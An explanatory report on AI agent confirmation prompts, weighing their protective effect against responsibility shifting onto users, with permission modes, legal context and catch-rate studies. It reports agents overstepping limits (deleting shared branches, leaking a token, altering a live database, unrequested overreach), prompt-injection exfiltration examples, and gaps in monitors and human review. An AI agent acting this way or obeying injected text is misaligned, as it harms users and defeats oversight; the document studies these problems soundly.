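# Whether Per-Action Confirmations for AI Agents Reduce Harm or Mainly Shift Responsibility to Users

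## What a confirmation prompt is and the two jobs it can do

A per-action confirmation is a prompt that holds a single action proposed by an AI agent until the user approves or refuses it. Software makers also call it an "approval prompt" or "permission prompt". It typically appears when an agent is about to delete a folder, send an email or pay for a flight. These prompts spread as companies moved from chatbots, which produce text for a person to use or ignore, to agents, which act directly on the person's files and accounts.

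An AI agent is a program that calls a large language model and gives it tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a connection to a calendar. The model proposes a step, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a research prototype from Microsoft, names two features that set agents apart from earlier AI models: their tasks can run for hours, and their actions can have irreversible side effects. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only after a person acts on it. An agent can act on its own, and a confirmation prompt makes it wait for a person's approval before it takes a particular step.

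Anthropic's Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, are personal assistant agents. According to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working after the user closes the chat. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements, budgeting and scheduling among their tasks.

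### From proposal to log entry

Suppose a programmer types "clear out the old test data" into Claude Code. The model looks through the project and produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular command, in this case one that deletes a folder. The model cannot run the command itself. The program around it does that, after first checking the request against the user's settings. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, a deny rule blocks a matching command in every mode. In the version that developers build into their own products, the program applies the session's permission mode and then the allow rules. If neither settles the call, it goes to the developer's own approval function, which can refer it to a person.

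The programmer now sees the command and a choice of answers. If they refuse, the folder stays. If they approve, the program runs the command, which deletes the folder, and passes the output back to the model so the work can continue.

Claude Code also keeps a transcript of each session on the user's machine. Agno, which makes a framework for building agents, stores approvals in a separate table from the ordinary traces of what an agent did. Traces pile up fast and people seldom read them, while approvals are few and auditors read them. Agno warns that a company that lumps the two together will either delete its audit logs too early or pay to keep traces forever. An approval record can show that someone pressed a button, but not whether that person read the command or knew that the folder held the only copy of something.

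A purchase works in much the same way. In an OpenAI demonstration that Keverenge describes, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. The user picks one. The dot then shows the order details and waits for approval before it places the order. The user makes two decisions, choosing what to buy and then authorizing the payment, and only the second is a per-action confirmation. Afterwards the user can review the work in a list of recent activity. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) shows such a list from several days of use.

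### The main permission arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to ask before every action. Claude Code's Manual mode comes close. It asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but it lets the agent read files in the project without asking.

Many products ask for confirmation only before listed or risky actions, and they differ in who chooses those actions. OpenAI trained Operator, its browser agent of early 2025, to ask before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. The model had to judge which actions were significant, so if it misjudged one, it might also fail to ask. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a more mechanical scheme for a platform where programmers store and review code. It sorts tools by whether they read, write or delete, and administrators set each tool to run silently, ask first or never run.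 OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that the agents businesses build inside ChatGPT need human approval by default for actions that can write data, though the agent's builder can change that. Dots combine fixed limits with the user's own choices. Background research uses read-only tools, users change passwords themselves, and Custom Rules let them require approval for particular actions or block them.

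An allow rule is a user setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. Its effect depends almost entirely on how wide the class is. A rule that lets Claude Code run a project's tests removes a dull prompt about a mostly harmless action. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command beginning with "python". A Python script can do nearly anything on a computer, so that rule comes close to switching the prompts off. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards disabled.

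Users can also turn prompts off. Claude Code's bypass mode runs almost everything immediately, and Codex has a similar setting called Full Access. Claude Code also has a stricter mode without prompts, meant for unattended automated jobs, which refuses any action that would otherwise have triggered a prompt.

The last arrangement is an automated check, a classifier that reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions this way, but it goes back to prompting the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a command can reach. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but only three did with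 the automated check in place.

Products often combine these arrangements. OpenAI's work products offer both confirmation policies for consequential actions and automated review of tool calls. The company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists Custom Rules alongside a separate check that runs before a dot acts.

### Protective effect and responsibility transfer

Companies that build AI agents present confirmation prompts as a safety measure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that asking before commands and edits keeps users safe but requires a lot of clicking. Clicking to approve an action also leaves evidence that the user agreed to it, which may matter in deciding who pays when something goes wrong.

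A prompt's protective effect is the expected harm it prevents, compared with the same agent running without it. Responsibility transfer is how much the user's share of the remaining loss increases because of the recorded approval.

A prompt can reduce harm and shift responsibility at the same time. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, ten of which would destroy something the user needs, at a cost of $300 each. Without prompts, the losses total $3,000, and the provider covers half, so the user and the provider each pay $1,500. With prompts, the user refuses four of the ten, which reduces the losses to $1,800, but the provider covers nothing the user approved. The prompts prevent 40% of the harm, yet the user's bill rises to $1,800 and the provider's falls to zero. This example leaves aside the time spent answering prompts and any useful deletions refused by mistake.

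A prompt can therefore have both effects, one of them, or neither:

| | The recorded approval moves loss onto the user | The recorded approval moves no loss |
|---|---|---|
| Users refuse some dangerous actions | Both: the user stops some bad deletions and bears the cost of those they let through | Protection only: the user stops some bad deletions, and the provider makes good the rest whatever the user clicked |
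| Users approve whatever appears | Transfer only: the prompt stops nothing, but the provider relies on the click to refuse compensation | Neither: the prompt stops nothing, and nobody gives the click any weight |

Whether a confirmation prompt prevents harm and whether it shifts responsibility to the user are separate questions that need different evidence. Experiments on what people refuse help answer the first, while contract terms, court decisions and refund practice help answer the second. If users in an experiment approve nearly every dangerous request, the prompt offers little protection, but a court could still decide that clicking "approve" doesn't make them responsible. Similarly, a contract that makes users answer for every action they approve doesn't show that they approve carelessly. Someone arguing that prompts mainly shift responsibility needs evidence both that the prompts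 prevent little harm and that they do transfer responsibility.

### Why irreversible actions matter most

A confirmation prompt can prevent at most the harm that would remain after the best available repair. When an agent makes a bad edit to a file under version control, which keeps earlier versions, the programmer restores the old version and loses a few minutes. A prompt before that edit prevents little harm. It also shifts little responsibility to the user, because there is hardly any loss to be responsible for. Both effects grow with the amount of damage that nobody can undo.

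Anthropic's design follows this reasoning. Edits inside the project folder skip the automated check because the programmer can review them through version control, and one Claude Code mode lets file edits run unprompted for users who prefer to review the changes afterwards. But a command to delete a whole disk or home directory still triggers a prompt in bypass mode, unless the user has turned that off too.

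The incidents that Anthropic has logged among its own engineers mostly involved actions that are hard to undo. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel lines of work on the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted to alter the structure of a live database. The token case involved no deletion, but disclosure can also be hard to undo. Although the owner can cancel a token, a private document can't be made secret again once someone has read it.

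Whether an action is reversible often depends on circumstances that the command does not show. A Git command that resets a project to its last saved state is harmless if the programmer has saved everything, but destroys a day's work if they haven't. Claude Code's automated check first looks for unsaved changes. A person whose prompt shows only the command would have to already know whether there are any, or go and check. Payments are sometimes reversible, but getting the money back takes effort and time.

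### Approving an action, a plan or the terms at sign-up

Users of agents agree to things at several points, and a per-action confirmation comes last. When they open an account, before any task exists, they accept terms of service. These are usually clickwrap, a contract that people accept by clicking a button and seldom read. Later they connect the agent to their other accounts. Voorhees found that a dot starts without access to other tools and requests it as tasks come up. A user who grants access to a mailbox makes many later actions possible without approving each one.

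Approval of a plan comes closer to the action. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype, shows the user a list of steps in plain language, which the user can edit and then accept by pressing a button. Mozannar and colleagues expect this to clear up misunderstandings early, when they are easy to fix, and to let people watch the agent less closely afterwards. In their example, an employee booking a shuttle to work corrects the booking link and pick-up point before the agent carries out the plan, then separately enters the payment details and approves the booking.

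That second approval is necessary because a plan leaves details unspecified. "Book the shuttle" doesn't give a final price, and "remove unused files" doesn't identify a folder. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent researches and writes a proposal without editing the programmer's code. The programmer approves the proposal by choosing an option that also determines how much they will see afterwards. One option moves the session to the automated check, while another keeps a prompt for every edit. So with a single click, the programmer can accept a set of steps and give up the chance to look at each of them.

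Anthropic's automated check reads the user's messages for signs of consent, so Anthropic had to decide how far an earlier "yes" extends. Saying "You can force-push" (a force push overwrites the shared history of a project) does not authorize any force push. The user has to name the branch, and the permission then covers only that one action unless they say it should continue to apply.

What a user loses by refusing also depends on when they are asked. Someone who declines the terms gives up the product, someone who rejects a plan has to explain what they want instead, and someone who refuses a single deletion gives up only that deletion. The prompt for a single action appears when the folder, price or recipient is already known, so the user has a better chance of catching a mistake than at any earlier point. For the same reason, the click is the best record a provider can have that the user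 agreed to that specific action.

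## The argument that prompts mainly place responsibility on the user

Critics of confirmation prompts think that this record of agreement is the main thing the prompts produce. Their argument has five premises:

1. The provider can't make the agent reliable enough to act unsupervised.
2. The provider therefore has the agent ask the user before each significant action.
3. The user can't judge most of these requests.
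4. The software records every approval.
5. When an approved action does harm, blame and financial loss follow the record.

If all five are true, prompts prevent little harm and leave users paying for more of the harm that remains. The conclusion fails if users can tell good requests from bad ones, or if the people who decide on refunds and damages ignore the click.

Companies largely concede that their agents are unreliable. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support page about AI agents in Windows, warns that models "occasionally may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs". It also describes prompt injection, an attack in which malicious text in a document or on a screen overrides the agent's instructions and may lead it to leak files or install malware. Under the page's stated principles, users approve the actions an agent takes, and agents keep logs that Windows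 can check for tampering.

Such a log could also help the user. Microsoft wants it to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, so a user could cite it to show that the agent proposed and carried out a deletion. The argument holds only if the record of the user's approval will count for more than the record of the agent's proposal.

This argument depends largely on whether users can judge what a prompt shows them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. People mostly report things that went wrong, so these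 figures can't show what share of all prompts users misjudge.

Some harm is not visible in any single prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action the user would allow on its own can complete a series the user has forbidden. Suppose a manager tells an agent never to send customer data outside the company. The manager approves copying a table of customer data into a report and, an hour later, approves emailing the report to a supplier. Both requests look reasonable, but emailing the report breaks the rule.

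The last premise, about blame and loss, has the least support so far. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that agreement transfers responsibility for safe use to the end user and leaves the provider responsible only for serious bugs. But it also says that the agent, as a stand-in for its designer's intent, is responsible for shielding the user from harm. Neither statement is evidence of what courts or refund departments do.

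### Critics of agents in general and of Windows in particular

Critics usually make only part of this argument, but Mukherjee and Chang (2025) make nearly all of it in *Agentic AI*. They imagine an agent that books a non-refundable flight, and they doubt that a traveler can give informed consent to choices whose reasoning even the developers may not understand. The provider can say that the agent acted autonomously at the user's request, which may leave the user to take the blame.

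In Mukherjee and Chang's example, however, the agent books the flight without asking. If users can be blamed even without a prompt, then a prompt adds only the extra blame that comes from the user's click. That extra blame might be substantial. Mukherjee and Chang also say that an agent's autonomy makes it difficult to hold the user responsible. It is less difficult once the user has approved the exact flight and fare.

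Microsoft's agents drew a more public complaint. In October 2025 the company announced a Windows version of Copilot Actions, an agent that works with a person's files and apps. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says the agent may ask users for additional approval before sensitive steps, "ensuring their consent and putting them in charge before anything critical happens". In November, as testers began to receive the feature, critics noticed that its support page recommended that users "understand the security implications of enabling an agent on your computer".

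TechRadar's *I get why some people are suddenly freaking out about AI agents* asked whether that sentence was a "get-out clause" for Microsoft. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sparks Security Fight Over AI Agents* quotes the gaming site Rock Paper Shotgun calling the company's protections "token safeguards". Slashdot's *New Agent Workspace feature comes with security warning from Microsoft*, a summary of an SC World report, quotes a critic named Krishnan as saying Microsoft gave customers very little meaningful advice on dealing with the risk.

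All three suspected Microsoft of leaving users to manage a danger it had not solved. But TechRadar was writing about a warning and Rock Paper Shotgun about a setting that is off by default, and neither is a per-action confirmation. TechRadar also thought "proceed at your own risk" was fair enough for an experimental feature.

The argument also applies to OpenAI's dots, but more to some of their prompts than to others. A user can spot a wrong dish or a surprising price in a dinner order without technical knowledge. A request that comes after a dot has worked in the background for hours is harder to judge, because the user hasn't seen the steps that led to it.

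### Security theater, compliance theater and the moral crumple zone

Three older ideas often come up in this debate, and they predict different things.

In *Beyond Fear* (2003), the security expert Bruce Schneier used "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer, such as posting National Guard soldiers with unloaded guns in American airports after the September 11 attacks. If confirmation prompts are security theater, they will reassure users, who will still approve most of the dangerous actions. Prompts could even increase harm, since a reassured user may connect a mailbox they would otherwise have kept away from the agent. Prompts can be security theater regardless of who bears the losses afterwards.

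"Compliance theater" is a looser term for procedures that an organization follows to satisfy an auditor or regulator, whether or not they work. If prompts are compliance theater, we would expect them to appear where a rule or an audit calls for them, and companies to count logged approvals without checking how many mistakes the approvers caught. Agno's advice to store approvals separately because auditors read them fits this, but a company whose prompts worked would also want good records.

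The idea closest to the critics' argument is the moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a person is held responsible for an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest human.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information from a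 control room that others had designed. Managers had also let a clogged pipe cause trouble for weeks.

A programmer who approves "python3 setup.py" is in a somewhat similar position, because someone else decided what the prompt would show. But the programmer can open the script and read it, while the operators had no gauge to look at.

Blame and financial loss don't always fall on the same party. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while the driver was charged with negligent homicide. The case is a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone, but it doesn't show a financial loss moving from the company to the driver. Responsibility transfer is therefore the narrower idea.

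| Idea | Prediction about harm | Prediction about responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Security theater | Users feel safer but refuse few dangerous actions | None |
| Compliance theater | Prompts appear where rules or audits call for them, whether or not they prevent harm | The company can show an auditor that a person approved |
| Moral crumple zone | None; users might stop many bad actions | The approver takes more blame than their control over the outcome justifies |

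### What the designer wanted and what the prompt does

People who say that prompts "exist to protect the company" may mean the designer's motive or the prompt's effect. Elish's definition covers both, since a person can become a moral crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally". A designer may hope that users will catch mistakes but build a prompt that few of them understand, and the company's lawyers may later rely on the log. Another company might add prompts only to limit its liability and find that users stop many bad deletions.

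Evidence about motive would come mostly from inside the company. If a firm tested a clearer prompt, saw users refuse dangerous actions more often, and kept the old prompt because its lawyers preferred it, that would be strong evidence. Public statements are weak evidence. In its sentence about additional approval, Microsoft promises both consent and control, and a reader can't tell which the company cared about more.

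The claim that prompts *mainly* shift responsibility to users is more useful as a claim about effects than about intentions, which outsiders would have to guess at. Evidence about which actions users refuse and who bears the losses could then show the claim to be wrong.

### Laws that require human involvement

Some companies have a reason to add prompts that is unrelated to shifting responsibility to users. Laws increasingly require human involvement in automated systems, and an approval button is an easy and visible way to provide it. Htin cites a California proposal that would require human approval before an AI system executes actions in critical infrastructure. A company could hardly comply without some kind of confirmation prompt.

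The EU's AI Act is less specific. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI built into some regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

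For most high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require approval of each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where the drafters evidently thought one person's confirmation was not enough. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing, migration and border uses.

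None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) also reports the second date.

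Htin objects that laws like the EU AI Act require a human to be present without ensuring that the person is able to oversee the system. If a regulator requires a task that people can't reliably perform, the overseer is set up to fail and then take the blame. This objection is a little unfair to Article 14, which does require that overseers can understand and interpret the system. But companies still have little technical guidance on what counts as effective oversight. By October 2026, the EU's standards bodies had published only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

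Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. But according to another firm, Freshfields, human involvement may support an argument that the system does only limited or preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the decision, which can qualify it for an exemption. Companies therefore still have some incentive to put a person at the end of the process.

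The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, creates a similar incentive. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. A company can avoid the article by having a human take part in the decision, which makes it tempting to add one who simply approves the machine's output.

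European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they revised in 2018, where they said that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If a recruiter's agent proposes to reject 300 applicants and the recruiter approves all 300 rejections in ten minutes, the company has a complete set of approval records. But it would struggle to show meaningful involvement, because the recruiter spent an average of two seconds on each applicant.

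The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly practical view in December 2023, in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the lender usually couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to. The ruling concerned two companies rather than a user approving an agent's action, but it suggests that a decision formally made by a human can still count as automated if the machine's output largely determines the result.

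These rules explain prompts in some products better than in others. An employer whose agent screens applicants has good legal reasons to involve a person. Claude Code deleting a programmer's files, or a dot ordering dinner, will usually fall outside both articles. Article 22 also protects the people a company makes decisions about, so it doesn't help a user whose own agent wipes their disk. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the related problem of bystanders, whom an agent's actions can affect although they never dealt with it. If an agent sends a colleague's medical details to the wrong address, the colleague hasn't consented to that, even if the user approved it.

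### The case for prompts

Defenders of prompts can first argue that prompts give users control, which is valuable even when nothing dangerous is happening. A user may refuse to send a safe, well-written email because they would rather phone. An automated check can scan for signs of danger, but it can't detect that the user has changed their mind. An experiment that counts only the dangerous actions people stop won't measure this benefit.

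Prompts can also catch misunderstandings that don't involve an attacker. In the case of the Anthropic engineer's old branches, a prompt that named the shared server would have let the one person who knew what the request meant approve or reject the action.

Attacks give the user a different kind of clue, which is that the requested action doesn't fit the task. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page instructs the agent to email the user's tax documents to a stranger. Writing a summary doesn't require sending an email, so a user can notice that the prompt is out of place without knowing anything about prompt injection. Experiments can measure how often users do notice.

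One defense of prompts is that shifting responsibility to users is partly their purpose. If the provider refunded every loss, users would have less reason to check whether a folder held the only copy of something before telling an agent to empty it, a problem economists call moral hazard. People who know they must approve each deletion, and may have to live with the result, might give clearer instructions and connect fewer accounts, in which case the shift in responsibility would produce some of the prompts' protective effect.

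Deterrence only works if users can tell which actions are risky. Higher stakes won't help a person judge a command they can't read. They may refuse more often, but they will refuse useful actions along with harmful ones, or stop using the agent. The argument for deterrence is therefore fairly good for purchases and emails but much weaker for shell commands.

Defenders also have a security reason to want a record of approvals. Sarginson (2026), in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, argues that agents need verifiable human authorization. An agent taken over by an attacker might claim an approval that nobody gave, and a reliable record would expose the false claim. The same record might later count against a user who did approve the action.

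Defenders can answer the claim that users can't judge the requests by pointing out that prompts can be changed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested a review screen that restates the user's original instructions and shows what the pending action would complete. People approved fewer unsafe actions, showed better understanding and decided faster with this screen than with a log containing the same evidence, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals. The result still counts against treating users' poor judgment as fixed, since part of the problem may lie in what they are shown.

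Asking less often may help too. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) argues that people approve by reflex when prompted too often, but that too few prompts allow irreversible damage. It proposes blocking dangerous actions outright, letting low-risk ones run and sending only the rest to a person. On this view, reflexive approval is a reason to use fewer prompts and doesn't show that prompts are useless.

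### Would a company give up its own shield?

Anthropic and OpenAI have been removing confirmation prompts, which counts against the claim that companies use them mainly to shield themselves from liability. A company with that aim should want many prompts. Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions with an automated check in place. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 would have needed manual approval, but only three reached a person once the automated check was added.

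Critics can reply that constant prompts annoy customers, who may switch them off or choose another product, so a company might give up some protection from responsibility to keep them. It might also rely on its terms of service, or on a record that the user chose to work without prompts. But these replies weaken the critics' original argument. If the terms already place the loss on the user, each extra confirmation shifts little more responsibility, and their complaint is mainly about the contract.

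The prompts that companies keep may be better evidence of their motives. A company worried about liability would keep prompts where a dispute could cost it money, while one worried about its users would keep them where users could lose the most. Claude Code's bypass mode still asks for confirmation before deleting a whole disk or home directory. A programmer in that mode has already chosen to work without prompts, so Anthropic would hardly need another confirmation to defend itself, and protecting the user seems the better explanation. The prompt before a dot pays for something fits both explanations, since it can stop an unwanted purchase and serve as evidence if the user later disputes the charge.

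## How often people stop a dangerous action when asked

Whether a confirmation prompt prevents harm depends on its catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses. In studies published in 2026, that rate ranged from 14% to 76%. Much of the variation comes from who the reviewers were, what the prompt showed them and how often they saw a dangerous action.

Real agents seldom attempt anything seriously harmful while researchers are watching, so most of these studies use staged dangers. In some, researchers place seeded dangerous actions, harmless imitations of dangerous requests, among real prompts to test whether the reviewer refuses them. In others, they simulate the whole task.

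### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest controlled study. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

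Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Each tester met only one seeded command, so chance alone would move the human figure by about two percentage points either way. It is less certain which commands and users the figure applies to. Anthropic doesn't list the commands. It calls the participants "professional testers", while a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, calls them developers. Their background matters because someone who rarely uses a command line could easily approve a command that a systems administrator would refuse.

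A catch rate also means little without the number of safe actions refused, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous action. Anthropic doesn't report that number for the testers or the check in this study. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's earlier figures for the check on production traffic, a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 17%, so the check evidently doesn't reach its 89% catch rate by blocking everything.

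Those earlier figures imply a catch rate of 83%. On synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, the check caught 88% before Anthropic strengthened it and 93% afterwards. Its score clearly depends on the test. A "clearly dangerous" command is presumably among the easier ones for both the check and people to catch. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the permitted scope or the risk is not, and many real misunderstandings are more like these requests.

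The testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's catch rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw a dangerous command that late. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case the drop overstates how much individual testers' attention declined.

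### What a person adds to the automated check

Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The check blocked 937 commands in total, so the check and the testers both stopped 137. That leaves 110 that neither stopped.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
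| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check can block a command, the two together stop 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. Adding the person raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were weakest on the commands the check missed. They caught 6 of those 116, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands are probably hard for anyone to judge from their text. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download tool is malicious and sends the user's data to an attacker. Willison doubts that any version of the check could stop this, and a person reading the same command would have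 little more information.

The figure of 943 also holds only if the person can't overrule the check. In Claude Code they sometimes can, because the agent may ask the user for permission after a block. If users answered these requests as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 commands that the check blocked. Knowing that the check had blocked a command would probably make them warier, but the study didn't test this.

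For someone using an agent with no automated check, the alternative to reviewing commands is no review at all. The testers did somewhat better than that, since they stopped about one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is compatible with the result if people read more carefully when they expect a risky change than when they are halfway through dozens of routine prompts, but the study offers no direct evidence on whether they do.

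### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also studied how the two arrangements performed on real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, 0 meant a reversible change in the local workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

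Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

This fits the experiment, but it can't establish that the check caused the difference, because Anthropic did not randomly assign sessions to the two modes. Someone working on a live database may keep manual prompts because the work is dangerous, which would make serious accidents more common in manual sessions even if the two kinds of review were equally good. People may also give the check their longest and most ambitious jobs, which would make serious accidents more common in the sessions that use it.

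The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the number of seriously harmful sessions was the same. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

A harmful action in a manual session may have run without anyone seeing it and clicking "approve". About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written allow rules for shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to let almost any command run without a prompt. The automated mode doesn't apply the broadest rules, so part of the gap may come from actions in manual sessions that nobody reviewed. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to assign users to a mode at random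 and count the harm in all their sessions.

### Experiments with higher catch rates

People did much better in a browser game where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, losing points both for approving threats and for blocking safe commands. Across more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, players caught about two-thirds of the threats on average (Wauters, 2026, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*). But about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew the point was to spot them.

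Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases an entire disk, but 35% of commands that tried to access things outside the project, such as stored cloud passwords. The command they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project's settings. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside address.

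Some of the players' success came from blocking too many commands. They blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

Two smaller experiments used everyday office tasks and purchases instead of shell commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 142 of 238 overreaching requests (60%) and about 6% of the required ones.

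Yan's participants approved some kinds of overreach far more often than others. They approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post announcing that the user was traveling only 21% of the time. About a third let the assistant read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet. Overreach is not always harmful, and a participant who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it. So the 40% who approved is an upper limit on how often people made a mistake by their own standards. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three permission designs, including one that blocked much less overreach, which is consistent with security theater.

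*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports a lower catch rate for conventional prompts. Its 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Most of the unsafe requests broke the user's instructions only in combination with earlier steps. The 20 people who saw only a short description of the action refused 45% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 57% among people who also saw the action's exact details, 68% among those who had these details plus the user's original instructions and a full log, and 76% among those who used the redesigned review screen described earlier. People using the redesigned screen also refused more of the safe requests than those who saw only the short description (14% versus 8%) and took longer to decide (a median of 33 seconds versus 16).

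| Study | Reviewers | Share of requests that were dangerous | Catch rate | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One request per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Wauters | Players of a browser game | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |
| Yan | 34 people without a software background | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% | 8% |

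Two other studies from 2026 instead measured whether people notice that an agent has gone wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a pile of résumés, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Of those who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% later reported anything unusual or questionable. An alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output raised this to 25%. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact gap is uncertain.

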